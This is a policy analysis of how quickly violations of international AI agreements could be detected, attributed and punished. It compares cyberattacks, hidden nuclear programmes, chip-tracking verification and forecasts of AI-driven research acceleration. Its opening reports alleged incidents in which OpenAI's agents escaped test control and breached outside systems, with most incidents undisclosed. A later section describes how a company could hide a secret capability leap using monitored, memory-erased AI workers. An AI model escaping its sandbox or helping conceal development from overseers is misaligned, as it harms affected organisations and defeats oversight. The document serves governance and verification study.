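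The publicly known AI cases are also only some of those that have occurred. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, describes a suit in which California's lawyers allege that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If so, the public knows about roughly a third of the incidents at one company. The others may have been trivial or harder to trace, but the figures do not show which, and nobody can count the breaches that the companies themselves have missed.

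These gaps make attribution look quicker and more reliable than it is. But the cases can also make it look slower than it would be if a culprit were about to gain a decisive advantage. None of these culprits was, so governments could usually take their time. North Korea was no harder to punish seven months after WannaCry than on the first day. If American officials had believed that they would be unable to punish it by Christmas, they might have acted on the moderate confidence they reportedly had in June.

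Suppose each of the six culprits would have gained a decisive advantage exactly a year after it started. Four would have faced a public accusation in time, all except those responsible for Lockerbie and SolarWinds. Only three would have faced a penalty in time, because the sanctions over WannaCry came almost sixteen months after the attack. With a deadline of six months, only the accusations and penalties over the *Cheonan* and Sony would have come in time. The CIA's reported conclusion about NotPetya would also have met that deadline, but only by about a month, which would have left very little time to organise a penalty that Russia could feel.

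This comparison probably makes the deterrer's position look better than it is, because five of the six attacks did visible damage. SolarWinds was the only one designed to stay hidden throughout, and its attribution would have missed both deadlines by many months.

### Behaviour after late punishment

North Korea did not become noticeably more cautious. Six months after South Korea cut off trade over the *Cheonan*, North Korean artillery shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. American prosecutors have since linked the hackers behind the Sony attack to two attacks that came after the sanctions of January 2015, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and WannaCry in 2017.

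Russian intelligence also continued its operations. Six weeks after the United States imposed sanctions over SolarWinds, Microsoft reported that the group behind that attack was sending malicious emails to more than 150 organisations. But espionage is hard to deter because all large states practise it and expect their rivals to do the same. Russia might also have done more without the sanctions.

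Libya is the best evidence that late punishment can work. It handed over the two Lockerbie suspects for trial in 1999, after seven years of UN sanctions, and accepted responsibility for the bombing in 2003. Investigators have not tied it to any airliner bombing after 1989. The sanctions hurt an economy that depended on foreign trade, and the Security Council had set out what Libya must do to end them. But Libya had also lost its Soviet patron, and the American-led invasion of Iraq came shortly before Libya accepted responsibility, so the sanctions may not fully explain its change in behavior.

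These cases also don't show that faster punishment would have worked better. The United States bombed Libya within ten days of the discotheque attack in 1986. The Lockerbie bombing followed less than three years later, and many investigators have suspected it was revenge.

OpenAI changed its practices before any court had ruled against it. By the end of August, it had announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its agents. In October, its chief strategy officer apologised to Australian members of parliament and described further measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Public embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and a sincere wish to avoid another accident could each explain the changes, and the company's statements do not show how much each mattered.

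Formal punishment has moved more slowly. Two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, fifteen state attorneys general told it to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). California sued on 16 November, almost four months after the admission. The state wants a court order against the company's practices, repayment of losses and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000 in penalties, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and an order restricting how the company tests its models could cost it far more.

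OpenAI says it has been transparent and that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. HeadTopics reports that police in Australia have not opened an investigation because nobody formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences there.

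Punishing companies for breaches they disclose gives others a reason to hide theirs, which would lengthen future attribution delays. The Australian government has accepted a review's recommendations for mandatory reporting within a fixed time, and it plans legislation in 2027. Companies that report promptly would probably receive some protection from penalties. They would then have less to fear from reporting a breach than from concealing it, provided that the penalty for concealment was large enough and the regulator had some chance of discovering the breach on its own.

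## How long a secret programme can stay hidden

Governments have hidden weapons programmes for between about two years and more than fourteen. Once outsiders found a programme, they rarely doubted whose it was, because its factory or reactor stood on a state's territory. Almost all of the attribution delay was the time it took to find the site and prove what it was for.

### Four hidden programmes

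The start dates in the table are approximate, except for the Soviet one, which is the date the ban took effect.

| Programme | Start | Discovery | Means of discovery | How near completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975 | October 1989 | A senior scientist defected | Already producing weapons |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | 1982 | Mid-1991 | A defector, then inspectors after a lost war | One to three years from a bomb |
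| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 | August 2002 | An exiled opposition group announced it | No uranium enriched there yet |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | March 2007 | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs | Months or less from starting up |

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty that banned biological weapons, then expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States raised the matter publicly the next year, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Suspicion therefore arose four years into the violation, but there was no convincing evidence for another ten years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute that worked on the weapons, defected to Britain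 in October 1989. The British and American governments protested in private, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites, but it enriched uranium elsewhere. When the American-led air war began in January 1991, the target list contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty. A preventive attack could not have destroyed the rest, because the attackers didn't know where those sites were. After Iraq's defeat, an engineer who had defected described the enrichment equipment, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away. Iraq had enriched only small amounts of uranium by then. Estimates of how much longer it needed to build a weapon vary with the number of technical problems they assume its engineers would have met.

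Iran's plant at Natanz was at a much earlier stage. When inspectors first visited in February 2003, they found about 160 assembled centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and underground halls meant for some 50,000. Building the plant in secret did not clearly break Iran's obligations, because the rules that applied at the time required Iran to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. However, Iran had broken other rules, including by failing to report uranium imports.

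Syria came closer to finishing. American analysts had noticed the building at al-Kibar before 2007 but could not tell what it was. In March 2007, Israeli intelligence reportedly copied photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer. They showed a reactor much like one in North Korea. American agencies soon had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. President George W. Bush later wrote that he told Israel he could not justify an attack without a firmer judgement on that point. Israel, acting alone, bombed the reactor that September. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, took until May 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor.

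The same evidence was enough for Israel within six months, not enough for the United States, and enough for the IAEA only after four years. Israel required the least confidence and believed it had the most to lose by waiting.

### How outsiders found them

Insiders or their files exposed three of the four programmes. The exiles who announced Natanz never fully explained where their information came from. Routine inspections exposed none of the four, mainly because inspectors visited only sites that governments had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA's older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, but that other states discovered each weapons programme, or its owner abandoned it, before it produced a weapon.

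Iraq's near success led governments to create the Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes it easier for inspectors to visit places a state has not declared. Baker found no known major failures in the inspection system since then, or in the strongest systems for checking missile treaties and nuclear test bans. But he counts at most a few known attempts to cheat under each system, so the record is short, and it would not include undiscovered violations.

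South Africa shows that it is reasonable to worry about secret programmes staying hidden. It built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s, dismantled them and told the world only in 1993. Other governments had suspected a programme for years, and South Africa had not yet joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have prohibited the bombs. But the world learned how many bombs it had built because South Africa disclosed the number.

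Iraq's programme also shows how detection usually improves. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, observe that each leap in detection followed a crisis. Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network led to closer analysis of trade and shipping records. Meanwhile, tools that help a country build a bomb improve steadily because companies develop them for other purposes. Learning from failure was tolerable in Iraq's case because other states could still disarm it. It would be too late to improve detection if the first undetected violation gave the violator a decisive advantage.

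Allison and Herzog also point out that some stages of a nuclear programme are much easier to detect than others. Making plutonium or enriched uranium takes large plants or releases detectable emissions, while the weapon can be assembled in a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. For AI, the closest equivalent is the supply of specialised chips.

### Deadlines for inspectors

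The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a bomb. Its model agreement with states, drafted in the early 1970s, lists the aims of inspection as timely detection and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". To decide what counts as timely, the agency estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. It then sets a goal for how soon it should detect a diversion of roughly one bomb's worth.

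| Material | Roughly one bomb's worth | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, or that a plant has separated from used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

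These are the agency's standard goals. It may inspect less often in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

The goals follow the conversion times only loosely. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have the parts of a weapon in ten days. An inspector who arrived after a month would meet the goal but be too late to stop the state from making them. Iraq tried something similar after invading Kuwait in August 1990, when it began a crash programme to make one bomb from reactor fuel that inspectors checked about twice a year. War interrupted the attempt before Iraq had extracted the uranium.

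Even when an inspector arrives before a weapon is finished, rivals have little time left to punish the state making it. The longest attribution delay that still allows deterrence is the time to advantage minus the response delay. If a state needs three months to make a weapon and its rivals need two months to agree on a punishment and make it take effect, inspectors have one month to find the diversion.

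The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lengthened the country's breakout time, meaning how long it would take to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it openly or secretly abandoned the deal's limits. American officials put this at two to three months before the deal, and wanted it to be at least a year for at least ten years. The deal therefore cut the number of centrifuges Iran could run and limited its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg.

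A one-year breakout time left room for the deal's own procedures. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, the dispute could last up to 24 days, and restoring United Nations sanctions could take up to about 65 days more. Together these steps could take about three months, which would have used up all of the earlier breakout time. With a year, about nine months remained for inspectors to notice a violation and for sanctions or military action to take effect.

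Breakout time covers only the production of the uranium, and Iran would have needed further months to build a usable weapon. It also depended on the deal, which the United States left in 2018. Iran then gradually exceeded the deal's limits, and by 2024 American officials estimated its breakout time at a week or two. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The shorter warning was one of their motives, because it gave them less reason to wait for proof.

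The figure also assumed that Iran would use plants that inspectors already watched. Iran could have begun enriching uranium for a bomb at a secret plant before anyone knew the plant existed. To make that harder, the deal let inspectors monitor Iran's uranium mines and mills for 25 years and its production of centrifuge parts for 20. Iran would then have needed secret sources of uranium and centrifuges as well as a secret plant, and each would have given others another chance to detect the programme.

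### When attribution is the slow step

Once somebody finds a hidden data centre, its location points to its owner, as it did with these nuclear sites, but other violations involving AI may not be tied to a particular place. No systematic record exists of how long investigators take in these cases, so the table relies on judgement about where most of the delay would occur.

| Violation | Likely slow step | Evidence that could identify the culprit |
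|---|---|---|
| Training a forbidden model in a hidden data centre | Detection | The site, its owner and its suppliers |
| Training one on rented computers | Detection, then finding the real customer | The provider's account and payment records |
| Stealing a model | Detection, then attribution | Traces of the intrusion, or later use of the model |
| Releasing a dangerous model anonymously | Attribution | Lists of who had access, and hidden marks in the copy |

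The company that owns rented computers is easy to identify, but it may not know what its customer is doing, and its records might lead investigators only to a front company. A government that detected a forbidden training run on rented computers could stop it at once by asking the owner to switch them off, then continue looking for the customer. Detection alone would deny the project its result, though the threat of punishment would still depend on attribution.

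Theft is harder to notice because the victim still has its model. Lohn (2026) argued before a US congressional commission in April 2026 that China had new reasons to steal American AI. Leading models had begun to give a practical advantage in cybersecurity. Anthropic had not let outsiders test its Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Lohn added that AI companies were even more attractive targets because they held thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities.

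A government that stole a finished model would avoid most of the time and computing power needed to train one, so its time to advantage would be short. The victim would have to discover a quiet intrusion, and the SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for about fifteen months. Even a well-founded accusation might come after the thief had used the model for a year.

Unlike a hidden project, an anonymous release becomes public immediately. Two leaks show how much attribution can vary, though neither leaker was a government with a professional interest in hiding its role. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Meta's LLaMA about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Meta has never publicly named the person. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model that belonged to the French company Mistral. Within days, Mistral's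 chief executive said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it, and that the copy carried a watermark. The difference was probably due in large part to the number of people with access to each model.

Releasing a model to everyone does not obviously give the person responsible a decisive advantage, because rivals get it too. The danger is that others will misuse it. Punishment cannot take back the copies, so the threat of punishment has to deter a potential leaker before the release, and one who expects to stay anonymous has little to fear from it.

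### How much computing power a state could hide

The most detailed published estimate of a hidden AI project comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and so delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation to the two governments, not a prediction of what they will do.

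Its forecasters estimated with 80% confidence that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power out of such a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. They assumed that both sides act competently and that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal starts.

Before allowing for the chance of later detection, the median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia chips released in 2022 that forecasters use as a unit of computing power. The scenario assumes the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, so the median would be about 0.75% of that total. In the branch that follows a covert Chinese project, the project has about 500,000, or 0.25%.

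Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* why the missing share is so small. Most AI chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could trace many of the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. He estimates that 98.5% of chips could be traced, leaving 1.5% missing, slightly more than the top of the forecasters' range. He says the forecasters calculated that a project with this much computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

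These figures come from a model whose inputs are informed guesses, because nobody has run an agreement like this. The team calls the work its best guess, and its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

American agencies might suspect a diversion long before they had "unambiguous evidence" of it, as they did at al-Kibar. China could therefore hide more without provoking a response if the American government insisted on proof that would convince sceptical allies than if it were willing to demand an inspection on strong suspicion.

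The forecasters also assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It could have started earlier, in which case some chips would already be missing when the inspectors began counting. China has already been acquiring chips that US export controls forbid. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power.

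Indictments and investigative journalism document diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. That is less than half of the smuggled total if Epoch AI's median estimate is right, and less than a fifth if the top of its range is right.

If all 660,000 ended up in a hidden project, they would be 0.33% of the 200 million units that the scenario assumes for 2029, which is inside the AI Futures Project's range. This makes the range look plausible, but it is only a rough check. Many smuggled chips probably went to ordinary companies whose data centres inspectors could easily find. Export controls are also much weaker than the proposed deal, under which both governments would help to trace the chips. But the smugglers were mostly businesses seeking profit, and a state's intelligence services might do better.

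A fixed stock of hidden chips can also become more dangerous over time. Alexander warns that better chips and algorithms may eventually let researchers train a dangerous AI on the hardware of a university department. He thinks neither side could then trust an inspection system, because a few scattered supercomputers would be enough to cheat.

Readers of the launch post disagreed about how soon this might happen. One argued that restrictions on giant data centres might not prevent disaster if researchers could still find and publish far more efficient methods. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms, by the commenter's own figure, depends on large amounts of computing power, which would keep a small hidden project behind. Neither claim settles the question, but the answer affects how much computing power inspectors can safely overlook. Missing 1% of it may be harmless for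 ten years if algorithms improve slowly, but not if someone discovers a method that needs a hundredth of the chips.

### Counting chips and watching buildings

Proposals for checking an AI agreement mostly deal with data centres that governments have declared, so their optimism should be applied to hidden ones only with care. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, separates inspectors' task of confirming what declared chips are doing from their task of confirming that nobody has a large collection of undeclared ones.

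The paper describes six ways of verifying compliance, including security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between them, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. It concludes that states could eventually become confident in such a system, but that the technical methods need substantial research before they could stop a determined state from getting around them. Methods that rely on people are available sooner, but Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear. For instance, whether a whistleblower programme works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

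Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful and expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. The four historical cases tend to support this view, since insiders or their files exposed most of the programmes. However, the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for more than fourteen years before one of its leaders defected. A small AI team with heavily automated research would have fewer people who could talk.

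Scher and Thiergart recommend finding hidden projects by tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors can count the chips at the factory and then check that they stay where they should. Searching for buildings is less reliable because developers may learn to split one training run across several smaller sites, which would force inspectors to monitor sites with only a few thousand chips.

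Inspectors could count chips in declared data centres immediately, if governments let them in. New chips could instead report their own location, for example through how quickly they respond to signals from servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart caution that this would require better protection against tampering. It also wouldn't help track older chips that lack the feature, which would be the most likely to have gone missing before an agreement began.

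Tracing existing chips is therefore a separate task, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) devote an appendix to it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence. Their proposed treaty would stop dangerous advances but leave current AI applications in use, so many chips would stay in operation and inspectors would have to keep accounting for them.

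In *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude that satellites and intelligence can show the broad shape of another country's activities, such as its investment in computing and electricity, but cannot reliably show what the computers are doing. Learning that requires the other country's cooperation. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort.

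The Oxford plan is based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that training across many sites will work almost as well as training at one, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. This makes its optimistic conclusions about declared data centres more convincing. But even if a system made cheating impossible at declared sites, a determined violator could still use undeclared ones, where the plan offers less help.

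Satellites are best at finding big new sites. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, examined a data centre under construction in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. The images showed buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, as well as differences between what the companies had announced and what was on the ground.

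The study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may lack clear features. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so a 50-megawatt site could run about 35,000 of them. A project with 500,000 H100s in one place would need about 700 megawatts and would be hard to hide, although newer chips can do the same work with less electricity.

Satellite images can reveal a site without showing what it does or what chips it holds. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whom the study cites, doubted in 2024 that images could reveal the number of chips or the power they use. FAS answers that images can still support broad estimates of capacity and provide an independent check on construction. Construction takes months or years, so analysts may notice a large site before any training begins there, much as outsiders found Natanz before it enriched uranium.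 They would not get this warning if the violator used a building it had already declared for another purpose.

Baker's comparison with nuclear arms control suggests that these difficulties can be overcome. States agreed to disclose the locations of nuclear power plants and even missile bases, and to let foreign inspectors in. With enough preparation, he argues, verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation includes setting up a limited inspection system early, since every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. But nuclear inspectors had decades to improve, and a government that begins counting chips only when an AI advantage is close will not have that much time.

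### Discovery before the deadline

A hidden project can be punished in time only if it is found before it gains a decisive advantage. In the four historical cases, discovery took about 2, 6, 9 and 14.5 years, an average of roughly 8. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert AI project would need just over ten years to gain a decisive advantage, and three of the four cases were discovered within that time. If the project needed five years, only Natanz would have been found in time, and if it needed one year, none of the four would have been.

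The table shows rough odds, calculated from this average with the earlier model, in which attribution is random and the time to advantage is fixed. The calculation assumes that outsiders have the same chance of finding a project every month and take eight years on average to find it. It also assumes that they know the culprit as soon as they find the site, and that punishment follows at once.

| Time to advantage | Chance of discovery in time | Smallest ratio of punishment to prize that deters |
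|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 0.4 |
| 5 years | 46% | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 22% | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 12% | 7.5 |

Four cases are far too few to establish a rate, and looking for chips is a different task from looking for reactors or centrifuges. The average would be longer if it included programmes that nobody has found. A country under intense suspicion would be exposed sooner than the average suggests. For example, after the exposure of Natanz, Iran built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, about three years after work there began and before it had enriched any uranium.

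To have a 90% chance of finding a project within ten years, inspectors would need to find projects in about 4.3 years on average, which is not much longer than it took at Fordow. For the same chance within one year, the average would have to be about five months. If that year also had to include three months for governments to agree on a punishment and put it into effect, the average would have to fall below four months.

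## How soon AI could give a decisive advantage

Once its computers are running, a covert AI project must still complete three steps to gain a decisive advantage. Its AI must first become good enough to speed up AI research. The faster research must then produce a large lead over rivals, and the project's owner must turn that lead into military or political power that the rivals cannot counter. Forecasters have company data and economic models for the first two steps, but little more than analogies with past weapons programmes for the third.

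### AI that does AI research

AI companies already use their own systems for part of their AI research and development. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and twenty other researchers, collects some of the companies' figures. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

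These shares overstate how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require AI to do half the work, and a tenfold increase would require 90%. Consistent with this arithmetic, Anthropic reports no sustained doubling of its research pace that it can attribute to AI.

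Most of the acceleration would therefore come as AI took over the last of the work. Raising AI's share from 90% to 99% would increase the pace from ten times the original to a hundred times, if nothing else held the work back. A rival that judged a project by its speed would get little warning, because the pace would only have doubled by the time AI was doing half the work.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also signed the paper, expects AI to take over the rest soon. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. This is his personal judgement based on public information. The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much such judgements can change. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, placed the arrival of superintelligence at the end of 2027, while its 2026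 scenario assumes 2030 if governments do nothing to slow it.

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter claiming that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the claim and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far AI progress would then accelerate. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports no consensus even on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. New data may not settle the matter, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

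### How fast a lead could grow

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill at Forethought, describes how AI could speed up its own development by improving AI software, chip technology or chip production. A software feedback loop could run inside existing data centres, while the other two need new equipment and eventually new factories. A defector in a hurry would rely on software, which is also the easiest of the three to hide.

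Whether a software loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research, which forecasters call r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also lets the same chips do more of it.

Suppose r is 1.5. Doubling the total effort makes the software 2.8 times as efficient. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but a workforce 2.8 times as large finishes it in about 70% of the time. Each round is shorter than the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each round takes about 23% longer than the one before, and the acceleration fades.

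Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the Hinton and Bengio paper, gives central estimates of r, a measure of the returns to research, of between about 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The Hinton and Bengio paper also estimates that one leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands of people who do such work today.

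Those estimates of r come from a period when researchers' computing power also grew every year. Some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from that extra computing power. If so, the returns would be lower than estimated for a project that expanded its AI workforce without adding computing power.

Forethought's 2025 modelling gives a wider spread of outcomes. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* ran a simulation many times with different values for the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. It found about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. The author based his estimate of the limits of software on guesses from people he interviewed. He later acknowledged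 in a discussion of the work that the true uncertainty was much wider than his range, which would make very large leaps more likely.

*AI 2027* describes a faster leap than most of these runs. A leading company's AI surpasses the best programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by December. The forecasters later moved their date to 2030, but this did not necessarily make the leap slower. The length of the leap matters to a defector whose AI is already close to automating research, and one that starts today also has to wait for the leap to begin.

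### Evidence that the loop is still too weak

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI is already speeding up its own progress enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. It defines algorithmic efficiency as how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms may make the next improvement harder or easier to find, and they also produce more capable AI that can help find it.

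The paper measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1.

If algorithms that are 1% better lead to more than 1% more improvement per month, the growth rate rises. In an invented example, the direct effect of better algorithms on further improvement is 0.4, the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.5, and the effect of capability on research is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so growth slows without more people or chips. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the effect of capability on research rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up even without more people or chips.

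To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% per point multiplies productivity by 2.4, while 15% multiplies it by four.

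The gain per point has been rising, so the paper does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note from METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

This finding conflicts less with the Hinton and Bengio paper than it may seem to, because Cunningham and colleagues measure what today's AI adds to the work of human researchers, while the estimate of tenfold progress assumes that AI has replaced those researchers. Both could be right if the loop is too weak now but becomes strong enough shortly before full automation.

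Other shortages could stop it. AI researchers might be plentiful but have too little good data or too few chips to run their experiments. They might also lack the judgement to choose promising ideas, in which case the remaining human researchers would hold them back. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. An AI could become extremely good at improving AI but remain mediocre at other tasks, such as designing torpedoes.

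### Whether a leap could stay secret

An AI company might complete a few months of very rapid progress before anyone outside it noticed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal essay on the EA Forum, considers whether a company could keep such progress secret from the public and much of its own government. It calls this "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

A company might keep its most advanced AI system secret because it fears that foreign spies would steal it, that competitors would race harder, or that its government would shut the project down or take it over. It would also have less need to release its best models, because they would be more valuable for doing research than as products.

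AI workers are also easier to keep quiet than human ones. The company can record everything they do, erase their memories and keep them from leaving. A few senior scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, while other AI systems watched the remaining human staff for leaks. Insiders or their files exposed three of the four weapons programmes in the previous section, and a project with very few insiders would be much harder to expose that way.

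The essay acknowledges several objections: large data centres are visible, foreign intelligence services would probably learn of the project, and a company that hid its best products might struggle to raise money. It estimates that a leap would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. At the lower end, a company could pay for it without telling investors much, but at the upper end it could not.

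Data centres would give outsiders little warning of a leap, because a company would build most of them beforehand and a change in their use would be hard to see. A whistleblower might not be believed, because the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI. One reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the AI at work, and the author became somewhat more optimistic that employees could make a credible case.

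All this is argument rather than evidence, and the author warns that the essay may fall short of some readers' standards of rigour. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), who interviewed senior American national security figures for OpenAI, share part of the concern. In *AI and International Security*, they warn that advances made within a small data centre may be essentially impossible for a rival to see from outside.

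How soon a government breaking an international agreement could gain a decisive advantage depends heavily on whether it hides the chips or only what they are used for. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, a covert project using the chips China could hide would be more than a decade from a decisive advantage. Such a project might have enough AI researchers. If a leading company's computers could run several million, a hundredth of that computing power could run tens of thousands, more than the number of people in the field today. The project would mainly lack chips for experiments.

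A declared data centre has no such shortage. If its owner told inspectors that the centre was serving customers but secretly used it for AI research, the project could have most of a leading company's computing power from the first day. Inspectors would not detect this violation by counting chips.

### From capability to power

In the third step, an actor whose AI is far ahead of its rivals' becomes able to ignore those rivals. The usual reasoning is that large numbers of AI systems working together speed up economic and technological progress, and that the resulting economic and technological superiority becomes military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this reasoning in *Against racing to AGI* but doubt it.

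Research can advance suddenly. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of predicting protein shapes. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years.

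AI also makes it cheap to try many ideas. Generous and colleagues estimate that a team of human experts might spend a million dollars developing one unlikely idea for breaking codes, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand such ideas for a few hundred dollars. This approach works best where a computer can check the answer. The paper puts new methods of finding submarines in the same class, but somebody would still have to build the sensors and test them at sea.

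Manufacturing is slower than research. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors call the effects of a leap uncertain partly because new supply chains take time to build, according to MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on their paper.

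Armed forces also take time to learn to use new systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well forces absorb it. But an actor that believed it was months from dominance might push through changes that a peacetime navy would study for years. AI could also shorten design and testing, so the usual ten years is a weak guide to the fastest possible programme.

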